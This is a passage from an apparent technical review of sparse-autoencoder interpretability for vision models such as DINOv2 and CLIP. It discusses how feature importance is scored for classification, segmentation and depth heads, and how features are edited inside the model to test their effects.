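The theorems apply to a single input and assume that the features feed directly into a linear layer, that the dictionary reproduces the activation exactly, and that removing a feature means setting it to zero. The DINOv2 score uses averages, which is still optimal if we measure the average output over the dataset and remove features in the same order for every image. But the best order for a particular image can be quite different, as in the example of the rare round tail.

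Another assumption is that the tests measure the raw score of one class. The original tests used probability, which also depends on the other classes. In the rabbit example, a softmax over the two scores gives "rabbit" a probability of 82%. Removing woodland leaves it at 82%, but removing long ears lowers it to 62%. So the optimal ranking for the raw score begins with woodland, which has no effect on the probability.

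Removing a feature with a negative contribution raises the class score, so the optimal removal order puts it last, after features that contribute nothing. A feature at the bottom of the list may therefore be strong evidence against the class. Ranking by absolute value is better for finding features that affect the score in either direction.

### When the dictionary misses something

The full equation for the head's output is

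Y = ZW′ + (A − ZD)Wᵀ,

where the last term is the contribution of the reconstruction error. The DINOv2 dictionary reproduces over 88% of the variance, but this does not mean that it accounts for 88% of the head's output. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the directions in which activations vary most, and a head may put large weights on directions in which they vary little.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that in language models, a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. If the error in DINOv2 is similarly predictable, a linear head could learn to use it.

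A seemingly good reconstruction can lose a lot of information. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Yet the autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero is so harmful that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

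For a linear head, accounting for the error term takes little compute. Researchers can calculate it exactly and list it next to the features, as if it were one more feature. They can also run the existing head on ZD instead of A and compare its accuracy on the two. If accuracy falls, the importance scores leave out something the task needs.

Training a new head on the feature strengths does not show how much each feature contributes to the original head. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports probes for 100 image classes, trained either on DINOv3's activations or on the feature strengths from various sparse autoencoders. Accuracy was above 90% in 18 of 19 cases. The features evidently contain plenty of information about the class, but a head trained on the original activations may still rely partly on the autoencoder's reconstruction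 error.

### When features occur together

Suppose one property of an image contributes 6 to the rabbit score, but the dictionary spreads it over ten features that fire together. Each feature contributes 0.6, so all ten rank below the long-ears feature, which contributes 1.0. The property would be easy to miss even though it has the largest effect.

In practice, sparse autoencoders probably split some factors across several features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from known factors, some of which were curved surfaces, such as spheres, that no single direction can represent. An ordinary sparse autoencoder split these factors across several features, and the best match for a factor explained only about 53% of its variance. Methods that learn small blocks of directions, and switch each block on or off as a unit, explained 93% to 97%.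 Applied to DINOv3, the block methods found such structures for lighting and shadows. The score of any single lighting feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder may therefore understate the contribution of lighting as a whole.

The contributions of features that occur together can also cancel. If two features always fire together and contribute +5 and −5, both rank near the top, but removing the pair doesn't change the head's output.

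In either case, the remedy is to add up the group's contributions. For a linear head, the total is exactly the effect of removing the group. Deciding which features belong together is harder. Grouping them by how often they are active on the same tokens is better than grouping them by how similar their directions are. In DINOv2's dictionary, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between these two measures.

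Some of DINOv2's features also come in pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, whose directions are almost exactly opposite, so their alignments have opposite signs. If white shirts add 2 to an output on some images and black shirts subtract 2 on as many others, their average contributions sum to zero, even though shirt colour changes the output on every one of those images. A group's contributions should therefore be summed for each token, and the absolute values of those sums averaged.

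### When the head is not linear

Many depth and segmentation heads have several layers, and a robot policy has a whole network after the vision model. In both cases, the slope of the output varies with the input, and the attribution methods give different results.

Suppose, for example, that we change the animal segmenter's head so that it subtracts 3 from its score and then replaces negative results with zero, a step called a ReLU. The edge token's score of 3.56, with 2.32 from fur and 1.24 from outline, becomes 0.56.

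| Method | Fur | Outline | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 | 1.24 | 3.56 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

Under occlusion, the two features are equally important, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. Integrated gradients divide the output of 0.56 between them in proportion to their strengths and alignments. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and the two measures agree only for a linear head.

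Ancona and colleagues found the same difference in image classifiers. When they removed pixels from a handwritten digit in ranked order, following the occlusion ranking changed the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, and following the integrated gradients ranking changed it faster after that. They recommend occlusion for finding the few features that matter most individually, and integrated gradients for measuring the combined effect of many.

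If ReLUs are the only non-linear steps in the head, integrated gradients can be calculated exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the path from the baseline to the input then divides into segments with constant slope, so one slope per segment is enough. Another option is the Sobol index, which Fel, Boutin and colleagues include in their comparison. It is calculated by randomly varying the strengths of all features and measuring how much of the output's variance depends on one of them, including its interactions with the others.

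Whichever method researchers choose, the optimality theorem no longer applies, so they need to run the deletion test rather than rely on the formula. Deletion is probably a better check than insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real input and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline. For features, that baseline is a token in which every feature has zero strength, which the vision model may never produce. Fel, Boutin and colleagues also found that importance estimates in a ResNet50 became more faithful in the later blocks, where fewer non-linear steps remained before the output.

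### When other weights would do as well

The score describes one particular head. Another head might make the same predictions with different weights, and then the scores would differ too.

One way this can happen is specific to softmax classifiers. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the class scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. In the rabbit example, this could lower woodland's alignment from 3 to 0 for both classes, and its importance from 6.0 to 0, without changing the head's behaviour. We can remove this ambiguity by subtracting each feature's average alignment across all classes from its alignment with each class, or by comparing two classes directly.

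When features always occur together, different heads can also fit the task equally well. Suppose that long ears and whiskers always appear together in the training images, at strength 1 each, and that the rabbit score should rise by 4 when they do. A head's alignments with long ears and whiskers could then be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4, and each head would fit perfectly. Long ears would score 4, 2 or 0 per token, depending on which head training finds. A high score therefore shows that this head uses the feature, but the task may not require it.

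One check is to train several heads on different subsets of the images, or with different strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and see which scores stay the same. Changing only the random starting point may not be enough, because a linear classifier's training loss has a single minimum under weight decay, so every run ends up near the same weights. New images can also distinguish the heads if they show one of the two features without the other. On a rabbit with its whiskers out of view, the three heads would add 4, 2 and 0 to the score.

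## Which DINOv2 features serve classification, segmentation and depth estimation

Fel and colleagues scored the importance of DINOv2's features to three linear heads on the same frozen model, and the kind of feature that scored highest differed by task. For segmentation, the top features were active along object borders. For depth estimation, they responded to perspective, shadows and texture. Classification used a much wider mix, including some features that are active everywhere except on the object in the picture.

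### The dictionary and the three heads

Fel and colleagues trained their dictionary of 32,000 features on the Base-size DINOv2 with four registers, using 1.4 million ImageNet images, or about 365 million tokens. Each token has eight active features on average. The autoencoder keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens, so a token from a complicated part of an image can have more active features than one from a plain part. The average feature is active on one token in 4,000.

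To make each feature's direction a weighted average of real activations, they grouped the activations into 128,000 clusters and averaged the centres of the clusters. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. (The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the centres.)

The classification head has one output for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fel and colleagues explain in the conference version of the paper that the segmentation head was trained on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, and the depth head on NYU, a dataset of indoor scenes. The depth head scores 256 ranges of distance, and a normalisation step combines these scores into a distance estimate.

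For classification, each feature has 1,000 importance scores. Fel and colleagues do not state how they combined these into one ranking per task. Summing the scores, taking the largest, or averaging their absolute values could each give a different ranking. For depth, the formula is exact only for the 256 range scores. The final distance is not a linear function of the features, because normalisation divides the range scores by their total.

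The dictionary was trained only on ImageNet, where most photographs show one main object, so the autoencoder may reconstruct a cluttered bedroom from NYU less accurately. If so, more of the depth head's output would come from the reconstruction error, which the ranking doesn't include.

### How much of the dictionary each task draws on

Classification draws on the largest share of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth. Fel and colleagues plot these shares but do not give numbers. Any number would depend on a cut-off, because a linear head's weights are almost never exactly perpendicular to a feature, so nearly every feature that the head receives has at least a small score. Fel and colleagues also describe the overlap between the three tasks as often minimal, but do not quantify it.

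They suggest that classification draws on more features because its head has a higher rank, meaning that its weights span more independent directions. This seems plausible, since a head that separates 1,000 classes has to make many more distinctions than one that labels the regions of a scene. The number of outputs can't be the whole explanation, because the depth head has 256 outputs and still draws on the fewest features. Neighbouring distance ranges probably need similar weights. The order of the three tasks may therefore depend more on how many distinctions each task requires than on how DINOv2 organises its features.

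Fel and colleagues then compared the directions of the 100 most important features for each task. Features from the same task resembled one another more than randomly chosen features did and spanned fewer dimensions, especially for segmentation and depth. The pattern was similar in a two-dimensional projection of the top 500, where the classification features were widely scattered, the segmentation features lay along an arc and the depth features formed two clumps.

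Some of this resemblance follows from how the features were chosen. Suppose a head has one output with weight vector w, and each of its top features has a cosine similarity of a with w but is otherwise random. Any two of these features then have a similarity of about a², because they share a component along w. If a is 0.4, their similarity is about 0.16, whereas two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude. The effect is weaker with many outputs, because the top features can align with different weight vectors. A random set of features is therefore too weak a baseline. A more informative test would pick the top 100 features for heads with random weights and check whether those features resemble one another just as much.

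The dictionary's features are also more clustered than they have to be. Fel and colleagues searched numerically for 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions that were as close to perpendicular as possible, and found a set in which every pair was within 4 degrees of perpendicular (a cosine similarity between -0.066 and 0.066). Many pairs of learned features are much more alike. One explanation the researchers offer is that DINOv2's activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the autoencoder places more features there. The convex hull restriction may also contribute, because it makes each feature an average of real activations, and these averages will be clustered if the activations are.

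### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

For many ImageNet classes, the highest-scoring features for classification included one that was active across most of the image but not on the object. Fel and colleagues write in a blog post about the study that two features tend to dominate each class, one active on the object and one active everywhere else, which they call an "Elsewhere" feature. In the paper, they give rabbits, foxes and cats as examples, where an Elsewhere feature was consistently among the top three. They do not report how many of the 1,000 classes have one.

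An Elsewhere feature for rabbits is active on background such as the grass, the fence and the sky, but only when there is a rabbit in the picture. Self-attention makes this possible by passing information between patches, so a token from a patch of grass can also carry information about a rabbit elsewhere in the picture.

Fel and colleagues traced the cause with RISE, the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, but recorded the feature's strength instead of a classifier's output. They used 8,000 masked copies of the image for each explanation. The score for location i is

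Γᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1],

where x is the image, m is a mask of ones and zeros, x ⊙ m is the image with the masked parts blacked out, and f is the strength of the feature. In words, it is the feature's average strength over all the runs in which location i was visible.

A made-up example shows how this separates an Elsewhere feature from a true meadow feature. The example has only two regions, a rabbit and a meadow, and each is visible in half of the runs, independently of the other.

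| Visible regions | Elsewhere feature | Meadow feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit and meadow | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rabbit only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Meadow only | 0 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Score for the rabbit** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Score for the meadow** | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both features are active on the meadow in the full image, but their masking scores are very different. The rabbit scores higher than the meadow for the Elsewhere feature, and the meadow scores higher for the meadow feature. A region with no effect still scores 0.5 here, because the other region is visible in half of its runs, so only the differences between scores are informative.

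In the real test, the animal or object consistently had the largest effect on the feature's strength, even though the feature was active elsewhere. This is good evidence about what causes the feature to activate, but it doesn't show what the feature does for the classifier, because the test didn't measure the classifier's accuracy.

Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a kind of logical negation, "not the object, but the object exists". The conference version also mentions another interpretation, that DINOv2 simply spreads evidence about the object over the rest of the image. Under this second reading, the autoencoder could be part of the reason the features are inactive on the object itself. It keeps only a few features for each token, and on a rabbit token those may be the features for fur, ears and the rabbit's shape. The encoder's scores before it discards the weaker features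 could help to show which reading is right. If it is the negation reading, the Elsewhere feature should have a low score on the rabbit's tokens. If other features are displacing it, its score there could be fairly high but just below the cut-off.

They also suggest that such features might be useful because the classification head averages the patch tokens, so evidence spread across the image could survive when something hides part of the object. The idea is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing accuracy on partly hidden objects with and without the Elsewhere features.

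### How a heatmap can mislead

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at heatmaps, which colour each patch of an image by the feature's strength there. This method can produce a very inaccurate name for an Elsewhere feature.

Suppose a photograph shows a rabbit on 64 of its 256 patches and a meadow on the other 192. A rabbit feature has strength 3 on the rabbit's patches, and an Elsewhere feature has strength 1 on the meadow's patches. Both have an average strength of 0.75 over the image. If both have an alignment of 2 with the "rabbit" output, each adds 1.5 to the "rabbit" score.

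The Elsewhere feature's heatmap would highlight the meadow but not the rabbit. Someone who saw only the heatmap might name the feature "grass" and dismiss it as irrelevant background, although it provides half of the evidence in this example. Someone who also saw its importance score might wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them. An engineer might then collect photographs of rabbits indoors to correct a reliance on grass that the classifier doesn't have.

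Editing the photograph would expose both mistakes. If we paint over the rabbit with more grass, a true grass feature stays active and the Elsewhere feature turns off. If we keep the rabbit and replace the meadow with carpet, the grass feature should turn off and the Elsewhere feature should stay active.

In segmentation, the head scores each patch separately, so giving the same feature a positive weight for "rabbit" would push the whole meadow toward that label. The feature could only help with a negative weight, as a sign that a patch is not part of the rabbit.

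CLIP, like DINOv2, has features that fire in one part of an image because of something in another part. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied these features in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, though CLIP is not strictly self-supervised. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a Large-size CLIP model, using 500 million image patches from ImageNet. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), works backwards through the network to find which patches caused a given feature to fire.

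The version that worked best uses layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the feature's strength among the inputs to the last layer, roughly in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the image. This takes one forward and one backward pass instead of thousands of masked runs. However, the result is calculated from the network rather than observed directly by changing the image.

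Han and colleagues checked the method with an insertion test, adding patches to a blank image. The feature recovered its strength faster when they added patches in the method's order than when they started with the patches where the feature had been most active. The gap was large across the layers, and the method's order was slightly better even for features that fire close to their cause.

In one image, a feature named "despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the main cause of that activity was a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Another feature looked like an open-mouth detector but fired only if eyes and a nose were also present, so it was described as a "roaring face".

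Han and colleagues also reviewed the first 100 features in each layer by hand, looking for ones that were most active away from their cause. The early layers had few, and all of those before layer 9 were features of the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. With a sample of only 100 features, the true share in that layer could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, and they acknowledge that judging by eye is subjective. If a similar share holds for DINOv2, naming features by heatmap alone would mislabel a substantial minority of those in the late layers, where most task heads are attached.

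### Borders and segmentation

The top 50 features in the segmentation ranking were all active along the edges of objects. Some were active along the ears and limbs of animals, others along the edges of towers and rooflines, and others along the spines of sea urchins. Their directions were also similar and formed a tight cluster in a map of the dictionary.

In the abstract of the conference version and on the conference website, Fel and colleagues write that segmentation "relies exclusively on boundary detectors". In the abstract of the current arXiv version, they drop the word "exclusively". The finding in the body of the paper is the same in both versions, and it supports only the weaker wording, because the top 50 features make up less than 0.2% of the dictionary and the other 31,950 also have scores.

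A linear segmentation head probably cannot rely exclusively on border features, because it scores each patch separately, and a feature that is inactive on a patch contributes nothing to that patch's label. Border features are active only in a narrow band around each object, so they are inactive on a patch from the middle of a large wall. The head still has to label that patch "wall" and not "sky" or "floor", and the evidence for that label must come from other features or from the reconstruction error. Since most of the area in a typical scene lies inside regions, a head that used only border features would probably segment very badly.

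These other features may rank lower because the score uses an average over the whole dataset. A feature for the inside of a swimming pool could be essential in the few photographs that contain a pool and still have a low average.

Fel and colleagues identified the border features by where they are active and do not report a masking test for them, so it is also less certain what these features respond to than it is for the Elsewhere features. A feature active along a dog's outline could respond to the edge itself, the dog, or the contrast between the dog and the background. Masking the inside of the dog while leaving its outline visible would help to tell these apart.

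### Three groups of depth features

Fel and colleagues investigated whether the 100 most important features for depth estimation respond to monocular cues, which are clues to distance that work with one eye closed. In a single photograph, these include parallel lines that converge as they recede, shadows that reveal the shape of surfaces, and texture that looks finer further away.

They altered images in five ways and measured how much each feature's strength changed. A local median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, suppressed shadows. A global blur removed fine detail. High-pass filtering removed gradual changes in brightness and left lines and other geometric patterns. A soft edge enhancement kept the outlines of objects, and geometric warping distorted the perspective. They then mapped the features, placing those with similar responses close together,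 and found three groups.

| Group | Alterations with the most effect | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Warping and high-pass filtering | Lines that converge with distance |
| Shadow | Median blur | Soft gradients of light and cast shadows |
| Texture | Global blur and median blur | Changes between fine and coarse detail |

Changing the image gives stronger evidence about the features than heatmaps would, but none of the alterations affects only one cue. A median blur removes fine texture as well as shadows, which is presumably why the texture features also respond to it. The shadow group is the least certain, because it differs from the texture group mainly in responding less to the global blur. Relighting a scene with computer graphics, so that the shadows change but the surfaces don't, would be a cleaner test.

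It is also unclear how many features belong to only one group. In the main text, Fel and colleagues write that "some" of the depth features respond to a mixture of cues. In the appendix they write "many", and in the blog post they write that most are mixed and only a subset is strongly selective. The three groups are probably better understood as tendencies than as separate categories.

They describe the groups as matching principles from visual neuroscience, meaning that the groups resemble the classical list of cues. They did not compare the features with brain recordings or with people's judgements of distance. The dataset could also have influenced the result. Indoor photographs are full of straight edges where walls meet floors and ceilings, so perspective features might be less important on pictures of forests.

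As with the Elsewhere features, the experiment measured changes in the features, and Fel and colleagues do not report how much worse the depth estimates became when they removed shadows or warped the perspective. A feature could respond strongly to shadows and have a high score, but the depth head could still give nearly the same estimate without that feature by using perspective instead.

### Features tied to one kind of token

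Some features are active only on certain tokens. To find them, Fel and colleagues calculated each feature's footprint, its average strength at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images. They then measured how spread out the footprint was by its entropy,

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the footprint at position t. A feature that is equally strong at every position has an entropy of ln 261, or about 5.6. One that is active only on the four registers, in equal amounts, has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.4. A feature that is active at a single position has an entropy of zero.

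Most features had high entropy. Some of the rest were active only in one part of the image, such as the left side or the bottom. In a related test, a linear classifier could recover a patch token's exact position until about layer 8 of 12, after which its accuracy collapsed. By the final layers, the remaining position information lay close to a two-dimensional plane, which suggests it was mainly rough horizontal and vertical coordinates.

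Only one feature was exclusive to the class token. It was active on every image and closely related to the vector that DINOv2 adds to the class token at the start. Its importance score for classification could be high simply because it is always active.

By contrast, hundreds of features appeared only in the registers. They responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style, rippling reflections of light and wide-angle lens distortion. Some seemed to track how much of a photograph was in focus.

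Heads for these three tasks normally don't take the registers as input, so importance scores should average each feature's strength only over the tokens the head receives. Averaging over all 261 tokens would give a register-only feature a nonzero score even though the head never receives it. Register-only features could still help with other tasks, such as judging whether a photograph is blurred.

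### Importance without an accuracy test

Fel and colleagues did not measure how removing any of these features affects task performance. They describe their evidence as observational, specific to the Base-size DINOv2, and dependent on the dictionary, heads and datasets they used. They also do not report the three heads' accuracy on the dictionary's reconstruction of the original activations, so we do not know how well the 32,000 features together can support each task.

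The importance scores cannot replace such a test, because they measure changes in the raw output, not in accuracy. The border features, for example, may well be redundant. They have similar directions and fire in similar places, so removing one might barely affect segmentation even if removing all 50 would affect it a lot.

To test this directly, experimenters could set the 50 border features to zero and measure segmentation accuracy again, separately for patches near borders and patches inside regions. As a control, they would remove 50 other features with similar average strengths. If segmentation relies on the border features, accuracy near borders should fall much more than in the control. If it relied only on those features, accuracy inside regions would fall just as much as accuracy near borders.

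The study doesn't show which features robot control uses either. Fel and colleagues tested heads only for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The abstract of the conference version opens with the remark that DINOv2 "sees the world well enough to guide robots", but this describes a use of DINOv2, and the later version of the abstract has no mention of robots. A robot grasping a cup might use border and depth features, but its policy normally has many layers after the vision model, so importance scores for linear heads cannot show whether it uses them.

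### Regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues themselves doubt that a single direction is the right unit for describing DINOv2. They propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which a token is a sum of several parts and each part is a weighted average of a few points called archetypes. A token from a picture of a rabbit might combine a point close to "rabbit" among the animals, one close to "brown" among the colours and one close to "fluffy" among the textures. Self-attention works in a similar way, since each of its parallel units, called attention heads, outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer then adds these outputs together. The activations provide some evidence for the hypothesis. Points on a straight line between two tokens soon end up far from any real token, while a path that steps between neighbouring tokens stays close to them. About ten archetypes per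 image also reconstruct that image's tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder does, although this is an easier task because the archetypes are fitted to one image and the autoencoder uses the same dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns. If the hypothesis is right, strengthening a feature should have its intended effect only until the token reaches the archetype, and pushing further would produce activations unlike any that the model normally computes. There would also be many equally valid ways to divide one layer's activations into parts, so two researchers could draw up different lists of the features that matter for segmentation and both be correct.

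## Changing features inside the model and watching the task output

Fel and colleagues ranked DINOv2's features by the weights of three task heads but did not remove any feature and measure the result. Other researchers have run this kind of test on DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP. They change a feature's strength while the model processes an image, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. The main difficulty is that an edit can easily change more than the intended feature.

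### Adding only the difference

For one token at one layer, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take the token's activation, h.
2. Encode h with the sparse autoencoder to get the feature strengths, z.
3. Change the strengths of the chosen features, which gives z′.
4. Decode both sets of strengths and add the difference to the original activation: h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z).
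5. Put h′ in place of h, run the rest of the model and the task head, and compare the outputs.

Replacing h with Dec(z′) would be simpler, but it would also delete the reconstruction error, which is (0, 0, 0.1) for the animal segmenter's shaded fur token. That token has fur at strength 2 and shadow at strength 1, and the head gives shadow no weight.

| Activation passed to the head | Coordinates | Score |
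|---|---|---|
| Original, h | (2.0, 1.6, −0.5) | 2.40 |
| Decoded without shadow, Dec(z′) | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2.32 |
| Original with only shadow removed, h′ | (1.2, 1.6, 0.1) | 2.40 |

Shadow contributes nothing to the score, as the third row correctly shows. The 0.08 drop in the second row looks like an effect of shadow but comes entirely from the lost reconstruction error.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use an equivalent method: they calculate the error first, decode the edited strengths, and add the error back. For a single feature k with direction w_k, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, reduce the formula to

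h′ = h + (γ − 1)z_k w_k,

where γ is the factor that multiplies the feature's strength. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 2 doubles it, and 1 returns the original activation exactly. A negative γ pushes the activation past the point where the feature is absent. No value of γ can switch on an inactive feature, because its strength is zero. To insert a feature, researchers have to add a chosen amount of its direction.

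If a linear head directly follows the edited layer, its weights already give the edit's effect on the raw score. Edits are more informative when the outcome is a label or an accuracy, when the head is non-linear, or when more blocks follow the edited layer.

### Controls

Some experimenters replace the activation with the decoder's output. They need to compare the edited run with an unedited reconstruction, not with the original model. In the toy example, the unedited reconstruction scores 2.32, the same as the reconstruction without shadow, so the comparison correctly shows no effect.

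A study of CLIP shows how large the correction can be. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an autoencoder called PatchSAE on all the tokens at layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model, with a dictionary of 49,152 features. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.25% with its original activations and 64.82% when Lim and colleagues used the reconstruction with every feature kept. An experiment that removed some features and got 64% would therefore have found almost no effect, even though accuracy was four points below the original model's. (A footnote suggests that they add the reconstruction error back, but doing so here would have restored the original 68.25%.)

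A second control, as in amnesic probing, is to make random edits of the same size, here by changing random features. However, features drawn at random from the whole dictionary are nearly always inactive, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. PatchSAE has about 149 active features per token, or 0.3% of the dictionary, so a random set of 100 would contain an active feature on only about one token in four. A fairer control picks random features that are active on the same tokens and changes them by the same total length.

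Researchers also need to measure off-target change, meaning any change outside the intended part of the output. For a segmenter, this could be the share of patches without sand whose labels change when researchers remove a sand feature. For a classifier, it could be the change in accuracy on classes that should not depend on the edited feature. An edit that removes sand from the segmentation map but also relabels the sky has probably damaged the activations more generally.

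### Removing sand from a segmentation map

Stevens and colleagues edited features in a frozen Base-size DINOv2 with a linear segmentation head. The head assigns each of an image's 256 patches one of 151 labels from the ADE20K dataset. It reached a mean overlap with the correct regions (mIoU) of 35.1%, which they describe as below the state of the art but good enough to study edits. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on 100 million patch activations from ImageNet.

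To find a feature, a user selects some patches of an image. The software lists the features that are strongest there and shows other images on which each one is active. The user guesses what a feature means and tests the guess by lowering the feature's strength in every patch. The edited tokens pass through DINOv2's last block before they reach the head, so self-attention can still spread the effect between patches.

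| Feature lowered | Change in the predicted map |
|---|---|
| Sand | Former sand patches become "earth, ground" or "water" |
| Painting | A framed painting disappears |
| Toilet | A toilet disappears |
| Bed | The pillows become "pillow" and the bedspread becomes "table" |
| Car | All the cars disappear, and so does a van |

The new labels are the most convincing part of this evidence because "earth" and "water" are sensible second choices for a beach. If the edit had badly damaged the tokens, the head would have been more likely to produce unrelated labels. The effect on the van suggests that the car feature covers more than cars, or that the edit also weakened something cars and vans have in common.

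Stevens and colleagues report that the rest of each map did not change meaningfully. They take this as evidence that the features are functionally independent, even though their directions are not exactly perpendicular. How strong this evidence is depends on the edit. If they multiplied the sand feature's strength by zero, a sky patch with no sand activation would not be edited, and its label could change only through attention in the last block. If they set the strength to the same negative value in every patch, the edit would also change the sky patches, and their stable labels would be much better evidence. The paper does not give the strength values used in these examples.

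The evidence is also almost entirely qualitative. Each of the five results comes from one picture, and Stevens and colleagues do not report an average effect over many images or a comparison with random features. They argue that an interactive tool lets users explore how features combine, which automatic measures do not. Such exploration is useful for forming hypotheses, but it doesn't show how often the edits fail. A larger test could lower the sand feature in every validation image that contains sand and count how many sand patches and how many other patches change labels. Repeating the test with equally strong random features would show how specific the effect is.

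The same method gave similarly specific results on CLIP, which is not strictly self-supervised, with a linear head that identifies 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. Lowering a "blue feathers" feature changed a prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Lowering a "yellow feathers" feature changed tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and removing a black-necklace feature changed Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler. These are also individual examples, but in each one the feature's supposed meaning predicted the kind of mistake, which is a stricter test than checking only whether the label changed.

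### Testing the features behind a class

Lim and colleagues tested sets of features across all of ImageNet. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image encoder's output with the text encoder's output for each class name. For each class, they counted how many patches in the training images activated each feature and selected the features with the highest counts. They then removed either these features or all the others.

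Removing a class's most frequently active features lowered accuracy sharply, and keeping more of them raised it. Removing random features, or features common across the whole dataset, had little effect until many were removed. With no features, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Frequently active features therefore don't necessarily distinguish classes, just as the made-up woodland feature had a high score for both rabbits and foxes.

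The comparison with random features is less informative than it looks, because most of the random features were probably inactive. The dataset-wide features are a better control because they are active by definition. If the features are selected using each image's true class, as the description implies, then keeping only those features leaks information about the correct answer. For example, a photograph of a rabbit would be classified using only typical rabbit features. Applying the rabbit selection to photographs of foxes would show how much the selection itself favours "rabbit".

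*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) runs a related test on DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on labelled images. It trains a sparse autoencoder for every layer, then selects the k features in the last layer that contribute most to the class score. Working back to the first layer, it selects the k features in each layer with the greatest estimated effect on those already chosen. It estimates each effect by multiplying the slope of the later feature or output with respect to the earlier feature by the difference between the earlier feature's strength and its median over the dataset.

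The study then measures how much of the class score survives when only the selected set C keeps its actual strengths, and the other features take their median values:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the score of the correct class minus the average score of all classes, G is the full set of features, and ∅ is the empty set. Suppose the score is 10 with all features, 2 with none and 9 with only the selected ones. Faithfulness, which measures whether the selected set is sufficient, is then (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 7/8, or 87.5%. To test whether the set is necessary, the study removes it from the full model. If the score falls from 10 to 3, the loss is also 7/8 of the range between all features and none. Both tests apply to the set as a whole rather than to a single feature.

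The table gives results for 1,500 ImageNet photographs, averaged over different values of k.

| Model | Score kept by selected features | Score kept by random features | Score lost without selected features | Score lost without random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 27.5% | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 27.0% | 99.7% | 84.4% |
| Supervised ViT | 94.1% | 30.2% | 99.6% | 78.1% |

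The sufficiency test clearly separates the selected features from random ones. The necessity test barely separates them for DINOv2, because removing the selected features destroys 99.8% of the score and removing random features destroys 90.1%. Without the random control, the 99.8% loss would have looked like very strong evidence that the selected features were essential. Since the edits affect every layer, damage may accumulate even when the features removed from each layer matter little individually.

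The choice of features also mattered more than the number of units. When the study applied its full method to DINOv2's neurons instead of its features, the selected neurons kept only 42.8% of the score. Ordinary gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and correcting them raised the share of the score that DINOv2's features kept from 64.1% to 85.1%.

The study's most practical result comes from the supervised ViT, so it may not hold for self-supervised models. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the ViT had learned to associate the two. The study found the graffiti feature by analysing a single image, removed it, and did the same for misleading features in six other classes. After these edits, the model gave a higher class score to an image of the real object than to an image with only the misleading cue 90.4% of the time, up from 85.4%. A method that examined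 the full training set of each class reached 91.7%. Overall accuracy, a useful measure of off-target effects, changed only from 84.9% to 84.8%, which shows that the edits did not simply weaken the classifier.

### New features or new uses for old ones

A model adapted to a task could either learn new features or connect existing ones to the task's classes. Lim and colleagues investigated this using MaPLe, which adds a few trainable tokens to CLIP's image and text encoders and leaves the original weights frozen. On 11 datasets, they compared the most active features for each class before and after adaptation.

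The table gives four of these, for the classes included in the adaptation. The feature counts are normalised averages per class.

| Dataset | Active before and after | Lost | Gained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
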